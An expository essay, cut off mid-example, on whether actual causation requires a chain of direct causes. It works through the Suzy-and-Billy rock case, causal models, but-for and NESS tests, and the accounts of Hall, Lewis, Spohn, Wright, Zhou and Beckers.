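# Continuity requirements on actual causation: must a chain of direct causes link every cause to its effect?

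## Actual causes, causal models and the two rock throwers

A continuity requirement on actual causation is a claim about what must lie between a cause and its effect. In its simplest version, it holds that whenever one particular event causes another, a chain of steps links the two, each directly causing the next. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether any such requirement is true. They usually argue over short invented stories, and the one about two rock throwers has become standard.

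Suzy and Billy compete to see who can shatter a bottle first by throwing rocks. Suzy throws a split second before Billy, so her rock breaks the bottle and his passes through the space where the bottle had been. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later. The philosopher Ned Hall told this story in *Two Concepts of Causation*, partly to show how ordinary such cases are. Most people judge that Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter and that Billy's did not. This verdict is hard to explain because the bottle was going to break whether or not Suzy threw. A continuity requirement offers part of an explanation, since a chain of direct causes links Suzy's throw to the shattering and no such chain links Billy's throw to it.

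The verdict is about actual causation, which relates particular events that happened, such as this throw and this shattering. Philosophers also call it singular or token causation. General causal claims, such as "thrown rocks break bottles", are about kinds of event. Billy's throw was the kind of event that breaks bottles, but it did not break this one. Hitchcock (2021), in *Pearl on Actual Causation*, adds that claims of actual causation depend on how events played out, that people mostly make them afterwards, and that they bear on blame. It may be hard to predict whether Suzy will throw or whether she will aim well, but once the bottle has shattered we know who is responsible.

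The question is whether Suzy's throw was *a* cause of the shattering, and an event can be a cause even if it isn't the one people would mention. Hall calls this the egalitarian sense of "cause". In this sense, the bottle's standing where it stood was also a cause of the shattering.

### A causal model of the two throws

Much of the recent work on actual causation uses causal models. A causal model consists of a set of variables, which stand for the things that could have gone one way or another, and an equation for each variable whose value the model is meant to explain. Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, give the rock-throwing story five variables. Each takes the value 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

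- ST: Suzy throws
- BT: Billy throws
- SH: Suzy's rock hits the bottle
- BH: Billy's rock hits the bottle while it is still intact
- BS: the bottle shatters

Nothing in the framework forces variables to have only two values. A finer model could have a variable for the speed of Suzy's rock, say. Two values are enough here, with three equations:

SH = ST

BH = BT and not SH

BS = SH or BH

Suzy's rock hits if she throws it. Billy's rock hits if he throws and Suzy's has not already hit. The bottle shatters if either rock hits it. The throws get their values from outside the model, because Suzy's and Billy's reasons for throwing are not part of the story. Both throw, so ST = 1 and BT = 1.

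Each equation shows how the variable on its left gets its value from the variables on its right, so unlike an equation in algebra, it cannot be reversed. If Suzy had not thrown her rock, it would not have hit the bottle. But if something had knocked her rock out of the air, she would still have thrown it. Each equation also covers possibilities that did not occur. The equation for SH covers two cases, one for each value of ST, and the equations for BH and BS cover four each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes two ways of understanding the equations. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who gave the framework its present form, takes them to describe the basic mechanisms of the situation. Philosophers such as James Woodward take them to express counterfactuals (statements about what would have been the case if something else had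 been), but the arithmetic is the same on either reading.

With both throws at 1, the values follow in order. SH copies ST, so SH = 1. BH needs Billy's throw together with a miss by Suzy, and Suzy did not miss, so BH = 0. BS needs at least one hit and gets one, so BS = 1. The same procedure works for the three other combinations of throws:

| Throws | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
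| Both (what happened) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Billy only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model can also be drawn as a graph, with an arrow to each variable from each of its parents. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers 2021) defines Y as a parent of X if there is some way of setting all the other variables such that changing Y then changes X. SH and BH are the parents of BS. ST is not a parent of BS, because once SH and BH are set, Suzy's throw makes no further difference to whether the bottle shatters. The graph has five arrows: one from each throw to that thrower's hit, one from each hit to the shattering, and one from Suzy's hit to Billy's. The arrows form no loops, and the values of the two throws determine the values of all the other variables.

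A path is a sequence of variables in which each is a parent of the next. Two paths lead from Suzy's throw to the shattering. One goes through her hit alone, and the other goes through her hit and then Billy's, since her hit prevents his. One path leads from Billy's throw to the shattering, through the variable for his hit (BH). This path exists even though his rock never touched the bottle, because an arrow requires only that one variable *could* make a difference to another under some setting. The same graph would also fit a case in which Suzy did not throw and Billy broke the bottle.

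The modeller's choice of variables affects the verdict. An obvious first model leaves out the hits and has a single equation, BS = ST or BT. This model is true to the story, but Suzy and Billy play the same part in it, so no definition of causation could count her throw as a cause without also counting his. Halpern and Pearl point out that the model fits equally well a different story, in which both rocks hit at the same time. They conclude that for one event to count as the cause instead of another, the model must contain a variable, here BH, whose value depends on which of the two was the actual cause.

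A sceptic may reply that the larger model has the answer written into it, since "not SH" in the equation for BH simply assumes that Suzy's rock arrives first. Halpern and Pearl concede some of this. Strictly, what stops Billy's rock from hitting an intact bottle is the shattering, and Suzy's hit stops it only by way of that. They therefore offer a second model, which follows the bottle through time and has no variable for whose rock did the hitting. With H₁ and H₂ for a hit at the first and second moments, and B₁ and B₂ for the bottle's being in pieces at those moments, its core is:

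H₁ = ST

B₁ = H₁

H₂ = BT and not B₁

B₂ = B₁ or H₂

Both throw, so H₁ = 1 and B₁ = 1. The bottle is already broken when Billy's rock arrives, so H₂ = 0, and B₂ = 1 because broken bottles stay broken. By their definition Suzy's throw is again a cause and Billy's is not, so the verdict does not depend on naming the rock's owner. The five-variable model is easier to handle, and most authors use it.

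### Interventions

Causal models are useful for working out what would have happened if a variable had taken a different value. To do this, we intervene on the variable by replacing its equation with the supposed value. We then leave every other equation unchanged and recalculate the values.

Suppose Suzy's rock had not hit the bottle. This intervention, written SH ← 0, replaces SH = ST with SH = 0. Both throws keep the value 1. BH is now 1 because Billy threw and Suzy's rock did not hit, so BS is 1 and the bottle still shatters.

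Suzy still throws in this calculation. We imagine that her rock disintegrates after leaving her hand, or that something swats it down. David Lewis, whose 1973 theory started the modern discussion, excluded from the assessment of causes what he called backtracking, which here would mean reasoning that if Suzy's rock did not hit, she cannot have thrown it. Interventions exclude it too, because changing one variable affects others only in the direction of the arrows. If changes also worked backwards, Suzy's throw would depend on her rock's hitting the bottle just as the hit depends on the throw, and we could not use dependence to tell cause from effect.

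### The but-for test

The oldest precise test for actual causation comes from the common law. One event is a cause of another if, but for the first, the second would not have happened. Hitchcock states it for models in two clauses. X = x is a but-for cause of Y = y when

1. X has the value x and Y has the value y in the actual case, and
2. there is some other value x′ such that the intervention X ← x′ gives Y a value different from y.

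Suzy's throw passes the but-for test as a cause of her rock's hitting the bottle, because setting ST to 0 changes SH to 0. It fails the test as a cause of the shattering, because Billy still throws, and with SH at 0, BH changes to 1 and BS stays at 1 (the "Billy only" row of the table).

Billy's throw also fails the but-for test, but for a different reason. If BT is set to 0, Suzy's rock still hits just as before. The test therefore counts neither throw as a cause, as *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (2025) points out, even though the bottle would still be standing if neither had thrown. Hitchcock traces this kind of problem to a 1925 law review article.

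This is a case of preemption, in which one event brings about the effect and a backup that would otherwise have done so does not. In symmetric overdetermination, by contrast, two events each suffice for the effect and neither preempts the other, as when both rocks hit the bottle at the same instant.

Lewis rejected one defence of the but-for test, which counts a shattering at a different moment as a different event. On this view, the actual shattering did depend on Suzy's throw, because without it the bottle would have broken slightly later, and with a different rock going through it. Lewis objected that the same reasoning lets in far too many causes. If someone drinks poison on a full stomach and so dies more slowly, eating dinner would count as a cause of the death. Hall reports a further objection, from Stephen Yablo. Suppose Billy has a "Smart Rock" with sensors, an onboard computer and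 its own propulsion, programmed to make sure the bottle shatters exactly as and when it in fact does. Suzy's throw is just right, so the rock never has to step in. Her throw now makes no difference even to the time or manner of the shattering, yet it still causes the shattering. The example is bizarre, but it seems to me decisive against this defence.

Another repair keeps the shattering as the effect but changes what we hold fixed. Suppose we set ST to 0 and keep BH at its actual value, 0. Then SH = 0 and BS = 0, so given that Billy's rock did not hit, the bottle would have survived without Suzy's throw. In *Causality Without Causal Models*, Halpern and Pass (2025) use a definition based on this idea, on which a cause is a but-for cause when certain actual facts are held fixed. The same method does not make the shattering depend on Billy's throw. Suzy's rock actually hit, and with SH held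 at 1, the bottle breaks whether or not Billy throws.

### Following the rocks

A more natural way to defend the verdict is to follow the two rocks. Suzy's rock hits the bottle and breaks it. Billy's crosses much the same gap, but there is no bottle there to hit. Hall says that a series of intermediate causes, continuous in space and time, connects Suzy's throw to the shattering, and that no such series connects Billy's. He uses "Locality" for the general thesis that causes are always connected to their effects in this way. Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Productive Actual Causation*, describe the same contrast as one between dependence and production, since Suzy's rock produced the shattering even though the shattering did not depend on her throw.

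The model also reflects this contrast, since Suzy's throw is linked to the shattering by her rock hitting the bottle, which happened, while the only path from Billy's throw to the shattering goes through his rock hitting the bottle, which did not happen.

The individual steps are harder to account for. The step from Suzy's throw to her hit passes the but-for test, but the step from her hit to the shattering fails it, because without her hit Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle. Dividing the flight into smaller steps does not help, since, as Hall observes, the shattering depends on none of the events along the rock's trajectory. Anyone who holds that a chain of direct causes links Suzy's throw to the shattering therefore needs another test for a direct cause. One can then ask whether such a chain links every cause to its effect and, separately, whether the first event in every such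 chain is a cause of the last.

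## Weak and strong forms of the requirement

The strength of a continuity requirement depends mainly on what counts as a direct cause. The but-for test fails at the step from Suzy's hit to the shattering, but two other tests do better. Each applies to a single step and uses only the equation for the event at the end of that step, which for the shattering is BS = SH or BH.

### Two tests for a direct cause

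In *Cost and Actual Causation*, Zhou (2017) gives an example in which Jack's flowers survive if he waters them and there is no hail, so Flowers = Water and not Hail. Jack waters them, no hail falls, and they survive.

Suppose we change the watering and hold everything else as it actually was. There is still no hail, but without water the flowers die, so the watering is a *direct difference-maker* for their survival. In general, let f_E stand for the equation of E. The event X = x is a direct difference-maker for E = e if X has some other value x′ such that

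f_E(x′, z) ≠ e

where z gives all the other variables their actual values. We hold them there even if a change in X would have changed them too, which is how this test differs from the but-for test. It is also why Suzy's hit passes, since with BH kept at 0 the bottle survives without it.

The other test comes from the law. The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed that a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set, or NESS for short, and Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, translated the proposal into causal models. A set of events is sufficient for E = e, in this sense, if E's own equation yields e whenever those events occur, whatever values the other variables have. Suppose C = c and E = e both happened. Then C = c is a *direct NESS cause* of E = e if some set W = w of other events that also happened meets two conditions:

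1. f_E(c, w, v) = e for every setting v of the remaining variables
2. f_E(c′, w, v′) ≠ e for some other value c′ of C and some setting v′

Condition 1 requires C and W together to be sufficient for the effect, and condition 2 requires W alone to be insufficient. Jack's watering meets both conditions when W is the absence of hail, since water and no hail together guarantee that the flowers survive, but the absence of hail alone does not. W can also be empty, as in the case of Suzy's hit, which is enough by itself to shatter the bottle.

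Wright calls the necessity in this test weak because the event must be necessary for the set to be sufficient, but it need not be necessary for the effect, since another sufficient set may also be present. "Necessary" could mean that the set is no longer sufficient once we remove the event, or once we replace it with some alternative. In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, Beckers proves that the two readings are equivalent for direct causes.

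The direct difference-maker test and the direct NESS test give different answers in symmetric overdetermination. Suppose two fires reach a building together and either would burn it down. The equation is E = X₁ or X₂, with both X₁ and X₂ at 1. If we change either variable to 0 and hold the other at 1, E is still 1, so neither fire is a direct difference-maker. But X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 1 are each sufficient for E = 1 alone, and the empty set is not, so both are direct NESS causes.

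Lee and Bareinboim, who use this example, also write that for two-valued variables the direct NESS test is equivalent to dependence with background variables held at their actual values. This cannot be right as stated, because each fire is a direct NESS cause, yet the burning does not depend on either fire while the other is alight.

### Zhou's weak and strong requirements

Zhou defines a weak and a strong continuity requirement. The weak one requires that if X = x is a cause of E = e, then there is a chain from X = x to E = e in which each member is a direct cause of the next. The strong one also requires that, for each later member Z = z of the chain, X = x belongs to a non-redundant sufficient set for Z = z, meaning one that stops being sufficient if we remove anything from it.

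Zhou's preliminary definition requires a direct cause to belong to a non-redundant set that ensures the effect whatever values the other variables take. This amounts to the direct NESS test. If C and W are sufficient together but W is not sufficient alone, we can remove unneeded members until the set is non-redundant. C will always remain, because no part of W is sufficient without it.

"Sufficient" has a wider sense in the strong requirement, since X may be several steps away from Z. Zhou lets the variables in between follow their own equations, much as someone at a new typewriter only has to press the keys. (With a worn-out typewriter the typist must also keep the parts working, and Zhou gives a second version of sufficiency for such cases.)

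Zhou then builds the strong requirement into a full definition of actual causation, which has four conditions: sufficiency, non-redundancy, abnormality and continuity. The Continuity condition says that there is an ordered set of events running from C = c to E = e such that

- (a) each member is a direct cause of its successor, and
- (b) C = c meets the other three conditions with respect to every later member.

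By this point Zhou has also added an abnormality condition to the definition of a direct cause. Roughly, there must be some situation, at least as probable as the actual one, in which the sufficient set is not fully in place and the effect does not occur. Zhou adds this condition to explain why people cite the striking of a match and not the oxygen in the room, a distinction that does not matter for causation in the egalitarian sense.

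The example of the two rock throwers shows what the Continuity condition adds. Billy's throw, like Suzy's, is by itself a non-redundant sufficient set for the shattering. Clause (a) rules out his throw as a cause because the throw is not a direct cause of his rock's failure to hit, and that failure is not a direct cause of the shattering.

Zhou tested the definition on 66 cases from the literature and found no conflicts with intuition. Zhou counted 27 conflicts for Brad Weslake's definition and 9 or 18 for Halpern and Hitchcock's, depending on whether omissions count as causes. I would not put much weight on these counts, because Zhou chose the cases, decided which answer was intuitive in each, and added a rule about intentional actions to handle examples the definition got wrong. The comparison also tests all of the definition's conditions at once, so it is weak evidence about the continuity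 requirement.

### Four forms inside a model

Zhou's weak requirement is already fairly demanding, but a requirement could be stronger or weaker. This section distinguishes four forms. They have no standard names, so the names here are new.

The strongest form of the requirement is that a *difference chain* must link cause to effect. This is a series of events, from cause to effect, in which each event is a direct difference-maker for the next. Suzy's throw, her hit and the shattering form a difference chain.

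A *joint chain* allows several events to make the difference together. It consists of stages, each a set of one or more events. The cause is the only event in the opening stage, and the effect is the only event in the final one. To check a step, we change every event in one stage, hold all variables outside that stage at their actual values, and work out the equations of the events in the next stage. Every event there must change. In symbols, if S is a stage and V = v is a new event in the stage after it, then

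f_V(s′, z) ≠ v

where s′ gives every variable in S a value other than its actual one, and z gives the rest their actual values. The same s′ must work for all the new events in the stage.

A stage may also carry over events from the stage before. An example that Beckers takes from Rosenberg and Glymour shows the need for this. A gang leader orders his gang to join him in a murder, and they all shoot the victim at once. With a single follower, the equations are:

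Follower = Leader

Death = Leader or Follower

Either shot is enough to kill, so changing only one of them doesn't prevent the death. But the stages {Leader}, {Leader, Follower}, {Death} form a joint chain, because changing the leader's shot changes the follower's, and changing both prevents the death. The leader's shot has to appear in two stages because it affects the death directly as well as through the follower.

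The rule that every event in a stage must change excludes events unrelated to the cause. Suppose D = C and E = B, where B is independent of C. If only one event in each stage had to change, {C}, {D, B}, {E} would count as a joint chain from C to E, although C cannot affect E.

A *sufficiency chain* is a series of events in which each is a direct NESS cause of the next. Beckers uses such chains to formalise Wright's account. If we leave out abnormality, Zhou's weak requirement is also for such a chain. The weakest form of the requirement is only for a *connected path*, a series of arrows in the model from cause to effect, whatever happened along it.

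Each form implies the one below it in this table, and the four cases show that none of the implications can be reversed.

| | Suzy's throw | Gang leader's shot | One of two fires | Billy's throw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference chain | Yes | No | No | No |
| Joint chain | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Sufficiency chain | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Connected path | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A difference chain is simply a joint chain with one event in each stage.

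To get from a joint chain to a sufficiency chain, we start with any new event in a stage. The actual values of all the other variables are together sufficient for it. If we remove the events of the previous stage from this set, the rest is not sufficient, because changing those events changes the new one. So if we remove them one at a time, the set must stop being sufficient at some point, and the event we remove at that point is a direct NESS cause of the new event. Every new event therefore has a direct NESS cause in the previous stage. We can trace these causes back from the effect one stage at a time, skipping any stage in which an event was only carried over, until we reach the original cause.

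A sufficiency chain implies a connected path because a direct NESS cause is always a parent. If C = c is a direct NESS cause of E = e, then C = c and some other conditions W = w are together sufficient for E = e, but W = w alone is not. So there is a setting of the variables in which W = w but E has some other value, and C must differ from c in that setting. Changing C to c while holding the variables other than C and E fixed would make E = e. C therefore makes a difference to E under at least one setting, which is the condition for an arrow from C to E.

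Other authors have defined close relatives of these forms. Beckers's "strong sufficiency along a network" resembles a joint chain in that it links a series of possibly overlapping sets, but each set must be sufficient for the next and need not make a difference to it. In *A Principled Approach to Defining Actual Causation*, Beckers and Vennekens say that one event contributes to another when a sufficiency chain links them. They also define a "possible contributing cause", for which the sufficient sets need not actually have occurred. This condition is slightly stricter than requiring a connected path, because Billy's throwing could contribute to the shattering but his *not* throwing could not, although the same arrows connect the variables in both cases.

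Zhou's strong requirement does not fit in this order. One of the two fires meets it, since that fire ensures the burning by itself, but no joint chain links that fire to the burning. An event can also have a difference chain to an effect without meeting Zhou's requirement. Let D = C and E = D or not C, with C = 1. Changing C changes D, and changing D while holding C at 1 changes E. Yet E is 1 whatever value C has, so no non-redundant sufficient set for E = 1 contains C = 1.

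### Locality

Hall's thesis of Locality requires the intermediate causes to be continuous in space and time. This is a requirement on the world, not on a causal model, which has no built-in distances or durations. The arrow from Suzy's throw to her hit would be the same whether her rock flew a metre, flew a mile, or vanished from her hand and reappeared at the bottle.

A chain in a model can therefore exist where Locality fails. If pressing a button here made a lamp light up on the Moon with nothing happening in between, the equation Lamp = Button would still give a difference chain with a single link. Locality can also hold where the stronger chains are missing. Each of the two fires may have spread to the building through an unbroken strip of dry grass without being a direct difference-maker for the burning.

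Hall considers Locality "at best a highly interesting contingent truth", not part of the meaning of "cause". It may hold in our world, but it need not hold in every possible one. He defines action at a distance as a case in which no continuous causal chain connects a cause to one of its effects, and he thinks such cases are possible. Someone who requires a chain in a model usually wants the requirement to hold for any causal structure we could write down. Evidence from physics could therefore count against Locality but not against that requirement.

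### Necessary, enough, or both

A chain requirement may mean that a chain of direct causes must link every cause to its effect. A different claim is that such a chain is sufficient for causation, so that the first event in any chain is a cause of the last. Either claim could be true without the other.

In Wright's account, as Beckers formalises it, a sufficiency chain is both necessary and sufficient for causation, because causation is such a chain. Beckers and Vennekens hold that a cause must contribute to its effect but that contributing is not enough. Beckers's definition likewise adds a condition about what would have happened if the cause had been different. Hall says that causation in the sense of production is transitive. If causation is transitive and every direct cause is a cause, then a chain of direct causes is enough for the first event to cause the last. But transitivity gives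 no reason to think that every cause is linked to its effect by such a chain.

Beckers and Vennekens also claimed that, for two-valued variables, the best-known rival definitions all make a sufficiency chain necessary. Beckers later found a counterexample:

E = (C and D) or A

A = not D

Here C = 1 and D = 0, so A = 1 and E = 1. Suppose that C loads D's gun, D does not shoot, and A shoots a prisoner because D has not. A's shot is sufficient for the death, and loading a gun that nobody fires does not contribute to it, so no sufficiency chain runs from the loading to the death. The standard Halpern–Pearl definition still counts the loading as a cause, because the death would have depended on it if D had fired. This seems to me a fault in the definition. Halpern and Pearl deny that the loading is a cause in a version of the story where A's decision does not depend on D.

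Requirements also differ in which pairs of events in a chain must be causally related. All the chains in the table are link-by-link, since they compare only neighbouring events or stages. Lee and Bareinboim instead require a path from cause to effect on which every intermediate event changes when the cause does and is itself a cause of the *final* effect. Between neighbours on the path they require only an arrow. Zhou's clause (b) relates the original cause to every later event. Hall considers an even stricter condition, on which each event in a continuous sequence depends on every earlier one, or would have done so if certain other events, such as Billy's throw, had not occurred.

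If causation were transitive, any chain in which each event causes the next would meet Lee and Bareinboim's demand on intermediates. Without transitivity, a chain may fail to meet it. An example is the model in which D = C and E = D or not C, with an event A added before C so that C = A and A = 1. In the series A, C, D, E, each event is a direct difference-maker for the next, so there is a difference chain from A to E. But C is not a cause of E by Lee and Bareinboim's definition, because E is 1 whatever C is. Every path from A to E goes through C, so no path meets their demand.

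## The case for requiring a chain of direct causes

When a switch in the hall turns on a lamp upstairs, we assume that something connects the two, even before anyone has found the wire. Hume built this assumption into his account of causation in *Of knowledge and probability*, a part of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He held that nothing can act at a time or place "ever so little remov'd" from its own. When distant things seem to cause one another, we commonly find on examination that a chain of causes links them, each touching the next, and when we cannot find the chain, "we still presume it to exist".

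Hume called contiguity essential to causation, but only provisionally. He said we may at least suppose it so, "according to the general opinion", until he could examine which objects can lie next to anything at all. He also held that one object can touch and precede another without causing it, and he thought the "necessary connexion" between cause and effect much more important. His presumption has led people to look for intermediate causes, often successfully. But it is weak evidence that such causes always exist, because anyone who presumes a hidden chain whenever none is found is no longer treating the question as open.

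### What Billy's throw leaves unchanged

Hall argues by comparing two cases, not by appealing to habit. In the first, Billy stays at home, and Suzy throws a rock that breaks the bottle. With no backup, the shattering depends on her throw and on every stage of the rock's flight. In the second, Billy also throws, a split second after Suzy. The shattering no longer depends on her throw or on any stage of the flight, though the events themselves are unchanged. It would be strange if her throw stopped being a cause because of a rock that never touched hers or the bottle.

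Hall generalizes this thought into a thesis he calls Intrinsicness. It concerns groups of events made up of an effect and all its causes back to some earlier time. If another group of events, under the same laws, matches such a group in what the events are like in themselves and how they are arranged in space and time, then the counterpart of each cause is a cause of the counterpart of the effect.

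The thesis has to include the events between a cause and its effect. Lewis had proposed a version about any "process", but Hall objects that the lighting of a fuse and an explosion could then count as a process of two events. Whether the first caused the second depends on whether that fuse ran to that bomb, which we can't determine from the two events alone. "Matches" also has to be read loosely. Billy's rock has mass and pulls very slightly on Suzy's, so her rock's flight differs slightly from the flight it would have had without him. Hall accepts that a near match must be enough, and leaves open how near.

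Hall uses Locality, Intrinsicness and transitivity to distinguish production from mere dependence. Hume had complained that defining a cause as something "productive" of another only offers a synonym, so Hall sketches a definition that uses only events, times and laws. A set of events at one moment is sufficient for a later effect if the laws guarantee the effect when those events, and no others, occur at that moment. The set is minimally sufficient if no smaller part of it is sufficient. When nothing interferes, there is usually exactly one minimally sufficient set at each moment before the effect, and its members are the producers.

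Hall then adds a check that amounts to a continuity requirement. Suppose the effect happens at 1:00, and we have found its producers at noon and at 12:30. If we trace the 12:30 events back to noon, we must arrive at exactly the noon events we already had. Otherwise some noon event would have helped to produce the effect without acting through anything at 12:30. The check excludes certain cases of double prevention, in which an event only stops something that would have stopped the effect. Where there is a backup, as with Suzy, the verdict is the same as in a matching case without one. Hall defines production in general as a chain of such steps.

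One reason to think that production matters in its own right is that we need it to explain what makes something the same thing over time. An electron here now and an electron there a moment ago can be the same electron only if the earlier one's presence helped to produce the later one's, and mere dependence is not enough. This argument supports production more than it supports Locality, because Hall's definition requires producers at every moment in between but puts no condition on where they are. He also admits that he has no positive reason to group Locality with the other two theses, and does so as a working hypothesis because no conflict among the three has come to light.

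### Building causation out of steps

Lewis had a different reason for requiring a chain, and his chains need not be continuous in space or time. In *Causation*, Lewis (1973) took another remark of Hume's, "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed", as a definition of causal dependence between actual events, the relation that the but-for test checks for. He defined a causal chain as a finite series of actual events in which each depends on the one before, and held that one event causes another if and only if such a chain leads from the first to the second.

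Lewis did not stop at dependence because he held that causation must be transitive, and dependence may not be. He gave no long argument for this, but the chain proves useful in cases of preemption. Beckers retells one of Hitchcock's. A trainee assassin shoots a victim, and if he had lost his nerve, his supervisor would have fired instead. With an added variable for the trainee's bullet in flight, the equations are:

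Bullet = Trainee

Supervisor = not Trainee

Victim = Bullet or Supervisor

The death does not depend on the trainee's firing, because the supervisor would have fired if the trainee had not. But it does depend on the trainee's bullet. Once the bullet is in the air, the supervisor has already held back, so without the bullet the victim would live. The bullet depends on the trainee's firing, so a two-step chain links the firing to the death. The second step, from the bullet to the death, relies on the ban on backtracking. If the bullet's absence meant that the trainee had never fired, the supervisor would have fired and the victim would have died anyway.

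Lewis's links need not be direct causes. He counts any dependence as a link, regardless of how much happens in between, so if a death depends on a poison swallowed a week earlier, his definition requires no intermediate events. The definition also fails in Suzy's case, because the shattering does not depend on her rock's flight. Lewis later changed the theory to deal with such cases.

Lewis kept the chain requirement when he extended his theory to cases involving chance. In his *Postscripts to "Causation"* (1986), one event also depends on another if it would have been much less probable without the other. Suppose a reliable system is about to bring about some effect. You throw a switch that turns it off and turns on an unreliable system, which happens to work. You made the effect less likely, but you still caused it, because a chain of dependence links your act to the effect. Some event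 in the unreliable system's operation would have been improbable without your act. The reliable system was already off when that event occurred, so the effect would have been improbable without the event.

Lewis allowed one relaxation of this requirement. A depression may cause a wave of bankruptcies even if no chain of dependence joins the whole depression to the whole wave, as long as a chain runs to each bankruptcy from some part of the depression.

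Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, points out that a theory's choice of basic causal relation does not settle whether causation requires a chain of such relations. Lewis requires a chain of dependence, and process theories require a chain of physical processes, such as a ball in flight or a sound wave. The main regularity and probabilistic theories do not require a chain, although they could add one. Requiring a chain is therefore a further commitment that needs its own justification.

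In *Direct and Indirect Causes*, Spohn argues for the requirement by defining direct causation first and then using it to define causation, rather than starting with causation and calling a cause direct when nothing comes in between. To judge whether A matters to B, we have to compare cases that are alike in other respects. If A is a direct cause, we can hold fixed everything in B's past except A itself. If A is an indirect cause, doing so hides its influence. If we hold the rock's flight fixed, for instance, the throw makes no difference to the hit. We would have to leave out the events through which A acts, but to identify those events we would already need to know what causes what. We can identify direct causes without this circularity.

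Spohn's theory is probabilistic, though he thinks it also applies to deterministic cases. A is a direct cause of B if A comes earlier and raises B's probability, given all the rest of B's past. This closely resembles the direct difference-maker test. Holding fixed only what came before A would give odd results. Suppose two players choose independently and their choices fix the outcome of a game. Whether one player's choice counts as a direct cause of the outcome could then depend on who moved first, even if the order made no difference to the game.

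Causation in general is then the transitive closure of direct causation, so A causes B if and only if a series of direct causes leads from A to B. Spohn considered many further conditions that a cause might have to meet and found that the plausible ones conflict. He settled on the closure because it is the widest relation that direct steps allow, so anything that counts as a cause on a stricter account also counts as one on his. Someone can therefore accept that causation requires a chain of direct causes while disagreeing about which chains are enough. Spohn gives little argument for the requirement itself, writing that he "cannot imagine" how indirect causation could extend farther than direct steps take it.

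Spohn also says the limit is acceptable only if time comes in discrete steps. If time is continuous and each variable belongs to an instant, then either there are no direct causes or they are simultaneous with their effects, and chaining them will not yield causation. Which causes are direct, and even which events are causes, depends on the chosen variables. For example, when a machine throws a die repeatedly, no throw matters to the next if the variables record only the results, but each throw does matter if they also record the state of the machine. The theory also assumes transitivity, which Spohn long resisted. He had doubted, for example, that the weather at the turn of the last century still influences today's.

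### One law for each step

In Wright's account, chains come from the nature of causal laws. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, trace the account to John Stuart Mill. Hume described regularities in which one kind of object follows another. Mill replaced the single object with a set of conditions, all needed for the set to be sufficient, and required a law to hold without exception under any conditions that could actually arise. Wright and Puppe regard the but-for test as a mere corollary of this account, which works only when there is no overdetermination.

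Wright defines a causal law as a statement that certain conditions, when they all hold, bring about their consequence *immediately*, whatever else is true. Each law therefore covers only one step, and linking a cause to a distant effect requires a series of laws in which the consequence of each supplies a condition for the next.

Causal laws also have a direction. We can deduce the air pressure from the reading of a working barometer, but no causal law leads from the reading to the pressure. Wright calls the relation that allows this deduction lawful sufficiency. He distinguishes it from causal sufficiency, the only one of the two that matters for causation, which covers what we can derive by applying causal laws one after another.

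Beckers found that Wright's account translates almost directly into causal models. He treats each equation as a bundle of causal laws. E = A or B, for example, contains two laws, "if A then E" and "if B then E". The sufficiency chains of the last section then correspond to Wright's series of laws, with one link for each step. Beckers considers the chain crucial to Wright's account, although Wright made it explicit only in a later version of the definition. Wright is sceptical of structural equations because he associates them with counterfactual theories of causation. Beckers replies that the equations can also express theories like Wright's.

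Under Halpern's earlier formalisation of the NESS test (2008), if the trainee loses his nerve and the supervisor shoots, her shot is not a cause of the death, even though the victim would have lived without it. Beckers considers this a decisive failure. A definition based on sufficiency chains cannot fail in this way, because such a chain links every but-for cause to its effect.

### Every but-for cause has a sufficiency chain

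This is the strongest formal point in favour of a chain requirement. Suppose that a deterministic model has finitely many variables and no loops, that C = c and E = e both happened, and that setting C to some other value c′ gives E a value different from e. Then a sufficiency chain leads from C = c to E = e. Beckers credits the result to earlier work with Vennekens. It can be proved by working backwards from the effect:

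1. Set C to c′ and recalculate. Some of E's parents change and the others keep their actual values. Let U be the unchanged parents, with values u, and V the changed ones, whose values go from v to v′.
2. The unchanged parents are not sufficient for E = e. They still have their actual values after the intervention, and E does not: f_E(u, v′) ≠ e.
3. All the parents together, at their actual values, are sufficient, because nothing else enters E's equation: f_E(u, v) = e.
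4. Start with U = u and add the changed parents one at a time, each at its actual value. As with joint chains, the parent that tips the set into sufficiency is a direct NESS cause of E = e. Call it P, with actual value p.
5. P is one of the parents that changed when C did. If P is C, the chain is complete. If not, P = p would not have occurred but for C = c, and we can go back to the first step with P in place of E.

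Each round moves one arrow back. The graph has no loops, so we never return to a variable, and it has finitely many variables, so we eventually have to stop. We can stop only at C. The intervention replaced only C's equation, so any other variable that changed must have a parent that changed.

The gang leader's order is a good test because both parents of the victim's death change. If the leader does not shoot, neither does the follower, so U is empty. If we add the follower's shot first, it is sufficient, and the chain runs from the leader to the follower to the death. If we add the leader's shot first, the chain is a single step from the leader to the death. Both are sufficiency chains, but neither is a difference chain, so the proof does not extend to the strongest form of the requirement.

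The full theorem shows that but-for dependence amounts to two sufficiency chains. One leads from the actual cause to the actual effect. The other leads from the cause's new value to a different outcome in the situation where we change the cause.

Requiring a sufficiency chain therefore never rules out a but-for cause, or anything else that is a cause under Lewis's 1973 definition in such a model. Each link in a Lewis chain is a case of but-for dependence and so has a sufficiency chain, and we can join these end to end. Lewis proposed his theory as an alternative to regularity theories like Wright's, but these causes all meet Wright's condition.

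The theorem does not support Locality, because its chains can include absences, such as the lack of hail that let Jack's flowers survive. An absence need not lie between a cause and its effect. The theorem also does not settle whether causes that fail the but-for test need a chain.

### A loaded gun that nobody fires

One way to argue for a chain in those remaining cases is to see what a definition without one lets in. Suppose that A loads B's gun, B never pulls the trigger, and C shoots a prisoner dead with another gun. With D for the death, the equation is

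D = (A and B) or C

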